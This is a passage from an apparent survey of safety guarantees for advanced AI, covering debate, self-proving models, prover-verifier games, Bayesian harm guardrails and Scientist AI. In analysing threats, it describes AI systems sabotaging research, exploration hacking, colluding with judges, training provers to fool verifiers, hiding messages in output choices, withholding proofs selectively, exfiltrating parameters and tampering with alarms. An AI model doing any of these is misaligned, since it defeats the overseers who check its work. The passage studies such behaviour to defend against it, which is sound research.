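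4. A program draws one combination at random using those probabilities and works out whether the main claim would then be true. If the estimator's new probabilities imply a different probability for the main claim from the one it gave before, the prover gains the difference on average if it named the direction of the error correctly, and loses it if not.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
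6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses the difference between the person's verdict and the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify the false one. The estimator can determine that the main claim is false, so it gives that claim a probability of 0. It then reports that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4.

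Suppose the prover now picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and a person judges it. The prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is zero. Under the older rules, the opponent would have had to guess which subclaim was false, and a lying prover would have won nine times in ten.

### What the theorem guarantees

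The theorem concerns a large set of questions, one of which is drawn at random for each debate. Let d be the number of rounds and ρ a measure, explained below, of how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts.

The completeness claim is that an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. This requires that the prover can answer every subquestion correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning its sensitivity is at most ρ. These conditions may fail for a small share of the questions.

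The soundness claim is that if a prover answers only a fraction c of the questions correctly, some estimator can limit its average reward to c/ρ^(d+1) plus a small allowance. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. If training brings both sides close enough to best play, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 - 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε measures how closely the conditions hold. For ε = 1%, that is more than 95%.

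This guarantee is an average over questions, whereas the 2^-100 error bound of a primality test holds for every number tested. A prover that is wrong on 4% of questions could be wrong on the ones that matter most. Repeating the debate does not reduce that 4%, because the errors come from what the prover has learned rather than from chance.

### Stability

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability p of being judged wrongly, the main claim has at most a probability ρp of being judged wrongly, no matter how the errors are correlated.

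Suppose a conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, and all ten are. A dishonest estimator can give the conclusion a probability of only 50% and each subclaim 95%, by claiming a 50% chance that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. These probabilities are consistent, and the estimator is off by 50 percentage points on the conclusion but only 5 on each subclaim. The prover therefore gains little by exposing the error in any one subclaim. Here ρ is 10.

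Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are less sensitive to errors in that evidence. If 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, the majority disappears only if at least two of the eight are wrong. Here ρ is 4, so an error of 50 points in the conclusion requires an error of at least 12.5 points in some study.

Every argument with q subclaims per claim is stable for ρ = q, since the conclusion can be wrong only if some subclaim is. The important question is therefore how large ρ has to be, because the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as ρ grows. Over five rounds, with stakes of 1 in the last round, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of 1/4,096 if ρ is 4, but only 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. A learning system would need an enormous number of debates to learn from a reward that small.

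Stability affects how useful debate is but not how safe it is, because the soundness claim does not assume stability. If developers set ρ too low, an honest prover with a correct but unstable argument may lose to the estimator. But a dishonest prover gains nothing by giving an unstable argument for a false claim. Mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step can ruin them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check them separately.

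### The estimator's work, and a corrected error

The researchers describe the estimator as needing computation comparable to the prover's. This is true in the complexity-theory sense, which requires only that the ratio between the two does not grow too fast, but the actual bound can be huge. With three subclaims per claim and four rounds, the whole argument has only 81 smallest claims, which a person could read in an afternoon. Yet with ρ = 2 and ε = 1%, the bound allows the estimator about 250 billion operations for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors, and any of those operations may be a query to the prover.

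The method could save work on much longer arguments, but only if ρ is below the square root of q, because each round multiplies the bound by roughly ρ² and the length of the argument by q. The bound may be far from the best possible.

The theorem shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, poses the problem of finding assumptions under which a fast algorithm could find the estimator, and suggests that no fast algorithm can do so in general. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

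The main theorem of the 2025 preprint was wrong. Its definition of stability limited changes in the probability of each subclaim given the others, when it should have limited changes in the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected the theorem, and became co-authors on the July 2026 version.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what one would need if developers trained an AI system by debate. Their system does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a report that would have taken people a week or two,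 and is then reset. The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small once the system is in use.
4. So few errors cannot cause a disaster in this setting.

A theorem about debate can support part of the second claim. The rest depends on facts about training, people and where the system is used.

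Training might stop at a point where neither system can improve by small changes, even though much better strategies exist. A system might also avoid trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and call it a major gap.

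The second claim also requires good human answers. Random mistakes should average out over training, but if people share a bias, the system would learn to exploit it. Developers can measure people's accuracy in mathematics, where they can check the answers, but people who do well there might do badly on questions that nobody can check. A model trained to imitate people would do most of the judging, and it might judge differently than they would or collude with the debaters.

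Buhl and colleagues propose to keep errors rare after deployment by having the systems debate every answer and action, then training them on the results. This works only if a few errors between updates do little harm.

That makes the fourth claim crucial, but an average error rate gives it only limited support. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The average run has only 10 bad actions, but the system could have the same average if it behaved perfectly in four runs out of five and took 50 bad actions in the fifth. Without a limit on how errors cluster, the chance of sabotage in a given run could be as high as 20%. Buhl and colleagues recognise the danger of coordinated errors, and their extra checks on the final report are meant to reduce it.

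They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Even a strong version would not cover the most dangerous systems, for which a single error might be disastrous. The argument also excludes questions that involve value judgements, so it could show that an AI research assistant is honest about experiments without showing that the research benefits anyone. Debate may be most useful for making early AI systems trustworthy enough to help with research on aligning later ones.

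### Experiments

The 2018 paper included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two systems argued for different answers about which digit an image showed, and each tried to get a simple image classifier, which received only a few pixels, to choose its answer. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models. Two debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge could see only the parts of the story that they quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

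These are large improvements, but the debaters had information the judge lacked and could prove it by quoting. A superintelligence would be more likely to have the same facts as its judge and reason about them better. Buhl and colleagues report that the benefit had not appeared in experiments where debaters had little or no extra information. They add that most experiments used the same set of reading-comprehension questions and debates that did not break claims down very far.

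The theory is about long chains of claims and subclaims, but in mid-2026 models were still poor at long debates. Irving told 80,000 Hours that their accuracy declined after a couple of exchanges, whereas people can debate for hours. Short debates may therefore not show whether obfuscated arguments will be a serious problem for stronger systems. Irving said in the same interview that this problem still had no good solution.

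### Guarantees that assume training works

In June 2026, Irving and others announced a nonprofit research organisation, now called Resolution, which works on debate among other approaches. One of its aims is to find asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if developers use enough data, training time and other resources. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove guarantees under assumptions about the training process, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

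This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves the hardest part of the safety case to experiment. A theorem that assumes training reaches the best play is no evidence that it will. An asymptotic guarantee also need not state how much training is enough, so developers could not tell from the proof alone whether a particular system had been trained enough. Resolution acknowledges that debate is useless if its safe equilibria "cannot be reached by practical training", and does not consider any single one of its approaches highly likely to succeed alone.

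## A single AI that proves its own answers

Debate works only if a second AI system can find the first one's mistakes and will point them out. If the second system is weaker, or cooperates with the first, the judge has little to rely on. Protocols with a single prover avoid this problem. Theorists have looked for claims about human judgement that one prover can prove without an opponent. Other researchers have trained neural networks to prove their answers, either to a fixed checking program or to a second network that learns to check them.

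### Why one prover cannot prove everything

Suppose an AI system goes through a contract with a million clauses, predicts whether a lawyer would call each one unfair, and reports whether the number of unfair clauses is odd or even. Nobody would need this result in practice, but it is the hardest kind to check because changing any one answer reverses it. A dishonest system can therefore falsify the result by lying about only one clause, and a verifier who asks a lawyer about 1,000 random clauses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the lie.

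If the lawyer's answers follow no pattern, the prover can't make up for this with other evidence, because the other 999,999 answers give no information about the one in dispute. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that when an oracle's answers are random, some computations of t steps have no single-prover protocol in which the verifier asks the oracle far fewer than t questions. This holds even if the verifier needs protection only from provers with limited computing power. That is discouraging, because under the same condition cryptography lets a verifier check ordinary computations with very little work.

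### Spot checks

Chen, Kalai and Xi get round the barrier in *How to Avoid Debate* by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the system reports whether most of the clauses are fair, and 70% of them are. Changing 1% of the answers can't alter that verdict, so a dishonest system would have to falsify far more than 1% to get a false one accepted. (The definition requires this for every possible contract, so a simple majority vote fails it, because some votes are nearly tied.)

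Random checks are good at finding errors this common. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the probability that 1,386 random checks find none of them is 0.99^1386, or about 9 in 10 million. With about 6,900 checks, the probability falls to 2^-100. These numbers don't depend on the length of the contract.

Spot checks alone can't show that the prover asked the oracle the right questions or drew the right conclusion from the answers, so the protocol includes interactive proofs of both. It must also stop the prover from changing its record of questions and answers after learning which entries the verifier will check. This is a risk when later questions depend on earlier answers, because several slightly false records may then be consistent with what the verifier has seen so far.

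To prevent this, the prover begins by sending a checksum, which is a short summary of the whole record. Any two records that are both close to the true one must have different checksums. For a record of five yes-or-no answers, two sums are enough to detect a single change:

| Record | Answers | Sum | Sum of each answer times its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Second answer changed | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 10 |
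| Fifth answer changed | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 13 |

A prover who has sent 4 and 10 can't switch to the last record, which has the same sum but a different weighted sum. A checksum that allows for 100 changes needs 200 numbers of this kind. The prover could still switch to a record very different from the true one, but the spot checks would probably expose that.

### Provers with unlimited and limited computing power

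This protocol is statistically sound, meaning its error bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. To achieve this, the verifier's computer must do more work as the record gets longer, but people still answer few questions.

A less demanding version has only computational soundness, so its bound holds only against provers who cannot break certain cryptography. The prover compresses the record into a short code, then reveals individual entries with evidence that they match the code. A prover who could find two records with the same code could cheat. In each run, the verifier checks 2/ε answers, or 200 if ε is 1%. The theorem limits the error probability of one run to 1/2, so 20 runs would bring it below one in a million but would require 4,000 human answers at that ε.

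Another version needs only one answer from the oracle, if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers. An incorrect answer polynomial differs at nearly every point from the one the oracle would produce, so the verifier checks one random point. But a random point rarely corresponds to a meaningful question, so a person could not supply the answer. The method suits a database better, because a database can be extended to a polynomial in a standard way. Even then, someone the verifier trusts must calculate the polynomial's value at the random point, which generally depends on every entry in the database.

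This version also assumes that a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is too hard for the prover. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by its AI, on some structured lattices. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) writes that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use, and that it does not weaken unstructured lattices. She adds that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect some encryption now in use and led the US authorities to urge a faster switch to newer methods.

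None of this breaks the protocol, but computational soundness assumes the prover can't solve problems that people can't solve either, and a superintelligence is the prover most likely to solve them. Statistical soundness is probably worth the extra work against such a prover.

### Are judgements about catastrophe robust?

Often a single human answer can reverse the result. Suppose a system claims that people would call none of the 10,000 steps in its plan catastrophic. One "yes" would make the claim false, so ε has to be below 1 in 10,000. Even the protocol that needs fewer checks would then check more than 20,000 answers, so people would do better to judge every step once.

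Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that a result which depends on a few human answers means little anyway, because people make mistakes. They suggest making results robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority. This protects the result from scattered mistakes, but not from a lie about one step. Suppose 101 people judge each of 10,000 steps, giving 1,010,000 answers. If everyone agrees about a step, lying about it requires changing 51 answers. Those are only about 0.005% of the total, so the protocol would have to check about 40,000 answers. Asking more people doesn't help, because the total grows as fast as the number of answers the liar has to change.

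Debate has an advantage when one step can be catastrophic, since an honest opponent who knows which step it is can point it out. A single prover is more useful when disaster requires many bad steps. If sabotage takes 500 bad steps out of 10,000, the chance that 300 random checks miss all of them is about 2 in 10 million. Developers could try to create such conditions by not giving a system any single action that can do great harm.

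The verifier also needs a description of the computation, which specifies what to ask people and how to combine their answers. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open what to do about tasks that nobody knows how to describe this way, and it includes no experiments.

### Self-proving models

Another group starts from problems that already have an interactive proof and studies how to get a neural network to act as the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such a network a self-proving model. The model answers a question and then has to convince a verifier, a fixed program that people wrote and proved sound.

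Finding a greatest common divisor is a simple example. Suppose a model is asked for the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. It answers 21 and supplies the numbers 7 and -3 as proof. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that 7 × 462 - 3 × 1071 = 21. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide 7 × 462 - 3 × 1071, which is 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. A model that wrongly answered 7 could not prove it, because adding or subtracting multiples of 1071 and 462 always gives a multiple of 21.

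A model is β-self-proving if, for questions drawn at random from a given source, it gives an answer that the verifier accepts with probability at least β. This probability is only an average over the questions. But the verifier's soundness error, s, limits the probability that it accepts a wrong answer to any question, from any model, however powerful. A β-self-proving model must therefore be right with probability at least β - s on questions from that source.

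Suppose a model answers 99% of questions correctly but can prove its answers to only 95% of them, and the soundness error is negligible. If the verifier accepts a proof, the user can rely on that particular answer. Without a proof, the user would know only that the model is usually right. When a proof fails, the answer is probably still correct, since four out of five unproved answers are, but the user has no guarantee.

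Amit and colleagues proposed two ways to train such a model and tested them on a simple arithmetic task. In transcript learning, the model imitates recorded conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. They proved that this method works under certain conditions, including convexity, which roughly means that training can't get stuck at a poor solution, but large neural networks don't meet that condition. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own conversations, and training makes the ones the verifier accepts more likely.

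Amit and colleagues regard the now widespread use of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as an implementation of the second approach. The two are similar, but soundness comes from the verifier, not the training. A program that checks code by running ten tests will reward any code that passes them, even if it fails on all other inputs. Systems that write machine-checkable proofs do have a sound verifier, and Amit and colleagues note that they can count as self-proving models. One example is AlphaGeometry, which formally proves olympiad-level geometry problems.

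### What happens when the verifier learns too

Nobody can write a sound verifier for a question such as whether an essay is fair, so prover-verifier games train the verifier along with the prover. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for giving the right answer and the prover for getting the verifier to say "yes", whether or not "yes" is right. They hoped that this training would produce a reliable way of proving things.

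The order of play matters. If the prover must choose its strategy first, the verifier can learn to exploit anything the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can just choose the right answer and ignore the prover, so it never learns to check anything. Anil and colleagues compared eight arrangements. Only two guaranteed a complete and sound protocol at every equilibrium, meaning a state from which neither side gains by changing strategy. In both, the verifier commits to its strategy first and sees the question afterwards.

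In one of their experiments, each image was a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign. The verifier had to determine the colour of the plus sign but could look only at the part of the image the prover chose. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and tried hard to fool it.

| How the verifier was trained | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, against a retrained prover | False claims rejected, against optimised messages |
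|---|---|---|---|
| With a prover that always argued for "yes" | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| With a prover that always helped | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(Anil and colleagues label the last two columns "precision" in some places and "specificity" in others. Only the second can be right, since a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have zero precision.)

The bottom row shows how badly a verifier can perform when it is trained only with honest provers. The results in the top row are impressive, but they cover only two kinds of attack, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier might accept other false proofs that are hard to find. A much more capable prover might find them.

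Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the method at OpenAI to language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. They alternated between training small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct and training provers to convince them. "Helpful" provers were trained to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong ones that it accepted. During training, helpful provers became more accurate and verifiers became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so training that makes a verifier harder to fool can also produce arguments that fool people more often.

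It also produces provers that solve fewer problems than models trained only to be correct, a drawback known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this by first training a solver to be as accurate as possible, then training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answers. If the solver is wrong and the verifier is sound, the translator will fail, as intended, to produce a proof that the verifier accepts.

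### Neural interactive proofs

In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. They showed that the earlier match between equilibria and sound protocols doesn't hold without certain restrictions on the players' strategies. They restored it by having the verifier minimise its error on the worst possible input instead of its average error.

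This definition is right but hard to train for. Developers have a finite set of examples, and standard training reduces average error. A verifier with a low average error may still accept a few bad programs, and a prover that found one could submit it every time.

In the first experiment, a verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten points each were the same apart from the labels. Verifiers that could question the prover learned to answer almost perfectly. In one simple method, the verifier picks a random point in one network and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. The verifier can't ask this when the prover sends the only message, and that version of the game did not improve the verifier's accuracy.

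The second experiment was more realistic. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met a description in ordinary language, and the prover was the stronger model GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The researchers also ran each case ten times and counted those the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced that number substantially, and a version with two provers did best. This measure is useful but covers only the programs in the test set. Hammond and Adam-Day write that the work should not "be understood as guaranteeing safety", and warn that their method trains powerful systems to mislead weaker ones.

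Zhang and Sedoc (2025) proved guarantees for conversations between a person and a language model, assuming that the person can confirm valid steps and spot errors before getting tired. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that their proof also assumes that the rounds of conversation are independent. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses an untrained language model as the verifier and notes that it may reject good arguments and accept bad ones when a subject is near the limit of its competence. The paper therefore claims only that the procedure helps to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.

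Without that assumption, extra rounds may not help. If 1% of flaws are of a kind the verifier never detects, its overall error is at least 1%, however many rounds there are. A hand-written verifier with a proof of soundness has no such blind spots within the problem it covers, but a learned verifier lacks this guarantee.

### Correct answers from a system with other aims

Even a perfect verifier checks only the answers people submit to it. A valid proof reveals nothing about the system's aims, since a hostile system has good reason to give correct answers while people are deciding how much to trust it. It could be copying its parameters to an outside computer while it gives those answers.

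A self-proving model only has to prove its answers on average, so it may fail to prove some of them, and the verifier cannot tell whether the model had no proof or withheld one. A model that proves 95% of its answers could leave unproved just those that would reveal a danger.

Many tasks also have more than one correct answer, and the system chooses which to give. If 1,024 programs meet a specification equally well, the choice among them can carry a hidden ten-bit message to another copy of the system. Requiring a proof that each action is acceptable would partly address this problem, as machine-checked proofs do for individual programs, but only where someone can specify which actions are acceptable.

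### The cryptographers' case for safety by design

Some of the people who developed these proofs want to extend the approach from answers to whole systems. In 2026 Goldwasser, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai founded the nonprofit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI. Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. The founders argue that testing finds failures but "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". They want developers to specify safety properties in advance and use mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment.

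The model for this approach is the history of cryptography. "Secure" was once about as vague as "safe" is now for AI. People invented ciphers, waited for someone to break them, and patched them. Then researchers defined security precisely and designed schemes that met their definitions under stated assumptions. In one such definition, an attacker chooses two messages and sees one of them encrypted. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess which one it was noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

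The comparison is encouraging, but that definition covers only the attacker's guess, not the outside world. A definition of safe AI would have to either describe effects on people or cover something narrower, such as a system that never sends its parameters out of a data centre. Cryptographers also design each scheme themselves, whereas a network's parts come from training, and nobody chose them for being easy to analyse.

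RESI's programme allows for some of this. It includes modular designs, proofs that certain goals are impossible, and the study of whether guarantees survive when people combine several systems, which is especially important for AI systems that run as many copies. The working groups' topics are still provisional.

RESI answers the question of whether this approach is fast enough with "it has to be", and adds that AI tools will speed up the research and that partial results can help along the way. Needing a result is not evidence that it will arrive in time. The point about partial results is stronger, because Barbara and colleagues' theorem, for instance, already gives developers a reason not to rely on spot checks for any claim that a single answer could disprove.

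## Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

The methods described so far check claims that are true or false, such as whether a program meets its specification. Whether an action will do harm usually depends on uncertain facts, so a guarantee may have to be an upper limit on the probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such limits for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks the ones that look too risky.

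The guardrail starts with many theories about how the world works and a chosen weight for each, called its prior. After each observation, it multiplies every theory's weight by the probability of that observation under the theory, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It calculates an action's probability of harm under each theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities is above a threshold.

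Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee with one member who is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, so the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still credible.

### Three theories about a chemical plant

Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant proposes to reduce the cooling, and three theories about the plant remain.

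| Theory | Weight | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| The equipment is sound | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| A valve is worn | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| The temperature sensor is broken | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The weighted average of the accident probabilities is about 0.006. The cautious bound depends on a plausibility cut-off, α. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The worn valve has 0.09/0.99, or about 0.09, of that combined weight, and the broken sensor has 0.01. A cut-off of 0.05 therefore keeps the first two theories and gives a bound of 0.01, while a cut-off of 0.005 keeps all three and gives a bound of 0.5.

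If the operators block any action with a risk above 2%, the agent can reduce the cooling under the first cut-off but not under the second. If the weights are accurate, 1,000 actions like this one would cause about six accidents. The second cut-off would prevent them, but it would also block about 994 harmless actions.

Someone who fully trusts the weights should assign a probability of 0.006 to an accident and weigh that against the benefits. The cautious bound is for people who want protection even if the true theory looks unlikely on the evidence so far.

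### The bounds and their assumptions

Let w be the prior weight of the true theory, and let δ be the acceptable chance that the bound fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 - δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability under any plausible theory. This covers every action at every time, even when observations depend on earlier ones, as happens when an agent's actions affect what it sees.

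The proof relies on the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its weight does not rise on average. It therefore behaves like the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If that price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could expect a profit by buying the stock and selling it after the rise. So there is at most a 5% chance that the true theory's weight ever falls to a twentieth of its prior. As long as the weight stays above α, the true theory counts as plausible, so the highest harm probability among plausible theories is at least as high as the true one.

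If the three theories about the plant began with equal weights, 95% assurance requires α to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. A cut-off of 0.016 excludes the broken-sensor theory, so the bound on the probability of harm is 0.01. For 99% assurance, α has to be below 0.0033, which brings that theory back and raises the bound to 0.5. People can't redraw the data the way a verifier can toss more coins, so they can increase assurance only by lowering α, which makes the guardrail block more actions.

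A second theorem covers independent observations from a fixed source. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the true theory's. In the example, the broken-sensor theory has the largest product, 0.005, so its harm probability of 0.5 is the bound. The theorem does not establish how many observations this requires.

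Both results assume that the true theory is in the set and has a prior probability above zero. If the true theory is missing, the results guarantee nothing, and the theories that fit the data best could still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

A developer could include every theory that a computer can run, but the true one would then start with a tiny prior probability. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior that halves with each extra bit in a theory's description. A true theory 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters of text) would have a prior of roughly 10^-301, and α would have to be even smaller. Almost any theory that the data had not flatly refuted could then block an action.

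*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* asks whether anyone can enforce a condition like this without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish. This seems impossible for dangers that nobody has encountered yet, because data can provide evidence against the theories in the set but can't show that one of them is right about something that has never happened.

The theories must also specify what counts as harm. Suppose one theory predicts accidents and another predicts recorded accidents. Their predictions agree until an agent disables the alarm that records accidents, after which the second theory fits the data better. With a low enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories until then, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm. If that attempt succeeds anyway, the guardrail may drop the first theory and no longer protect against tampering.

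### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose one of ten levers on a machine. Each lever was described by ten random bits that the agent could see. Another ten bits, which were hidden, determined the average reward from each lever, so there were 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the levers with the highest rewards were the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games of at most 25 turns each.

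| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions if it blocked small risks, many if it allowed a 10% risk per turn |
| Uses the weighted average | No explosions if it blocked small risks, frequent ones otherwise, and generally less reward than when the true theory was known |
| Uses plausible theories, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it blocked almost everything |
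| Uses plausible theories, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it blocked very little |
| Uses the largest product of weight and harm | About as cautious as α near 0 |

The first row shows why limiting the risk of each action is not enough. If every turn carries a 10% risk of an explosion, 93% of 25-turn games end in one, even when the risk is known exactly.

For intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But with 1,024 equally weighted theories, 95% assurance requires α to be below 0.00005, and with α near zero the guardrail refused almost every action. The settings with a strong guarantee were therefore of little use in this game. The game was also small enough for a computer to update every theory exactly, which nobody can do for the real world.

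### An agent that respects precedent

Some overcaution never goes away, because no amount of data can rule out the theory that everything works as it seems to, except that one particular untried action leads to disaster. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses this overcaution, normally a drawback, to prove a safety theorem.

Their agent ranks its theories by weight and keeps the top ones until they make up a fraction β of the total weight. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among those theories. For any event that has never happened, there is a "doom" theory that matches the real world except that all rewards stop forever once the event occurs. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish this theory from the truth, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If β is high enough, the agent never discards the doom theory,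 and its worst-case estimate of the reward from causing the event is zero.

If v is the prior probability of the doom theory, then with probability at least 1 - (1 - β)/v, the agent never causes the event for the first time. Designers need not describe the event or even be able to recognise it, but a computer must be able to detect it within certain limits on time and memory.

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose that describing the event adds 20 bits to a theory, so the doom theory has about a millionth of the true theory's weight. To guarantee a risk below 1%, β would have to be above 0.99999999, even if the agent were otherwise almost certain how the world works. The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid the first release of a new toxin may also avoid the first cure for a disease.

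An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. It does so when, according to its theories, the mentor might earn much more than the agent's worst-case estimate for itself, or when every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that the probability of its asking for help falls towards zero. They give no limit on how long either takes, and they can compute the agent's behaviour only for very simple sets of theories.

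The safety theorem covers only the agent's own choices, so the mentor has to be trustworthy. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward. Heads is chosen more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic the agent is, and an observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This would probably never have happened if the mentor had made every choice. But a very pessimistic agent is unlikely to make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor usually makes it. Similarly, an agent could bring a chemical plant close to its limits and leave an engineer to take the ordinary step that causes the accident.

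### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system whose core is a predictor that estimates probabilities and has no goals. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists.

The predictor's training data records measurements and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as claims that somebody made. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, not that the Earth is doing so. The predictor has to estimate whether a claim is true as part of explaining why someone made it. This is meant to let it learn from human writing without learning to imitate human goals.

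The predictor also serves as its own guardrail. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor's answer is 55%, but it estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system withholds it.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

A predictor that underestimated harm in just the wrong places could let a disaster through. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is very unlikely to produce one. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with its guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding every answer. They prove that

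probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The loss measures how far a predictor is from the honest answers. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, at any level of loss, among randomly initialised predictors with about that loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 10^-20 and C a million, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 10^-14. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but the bound is useful only if R and C are small.

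The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 users takes 100 bad replies to each. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10^-20000.

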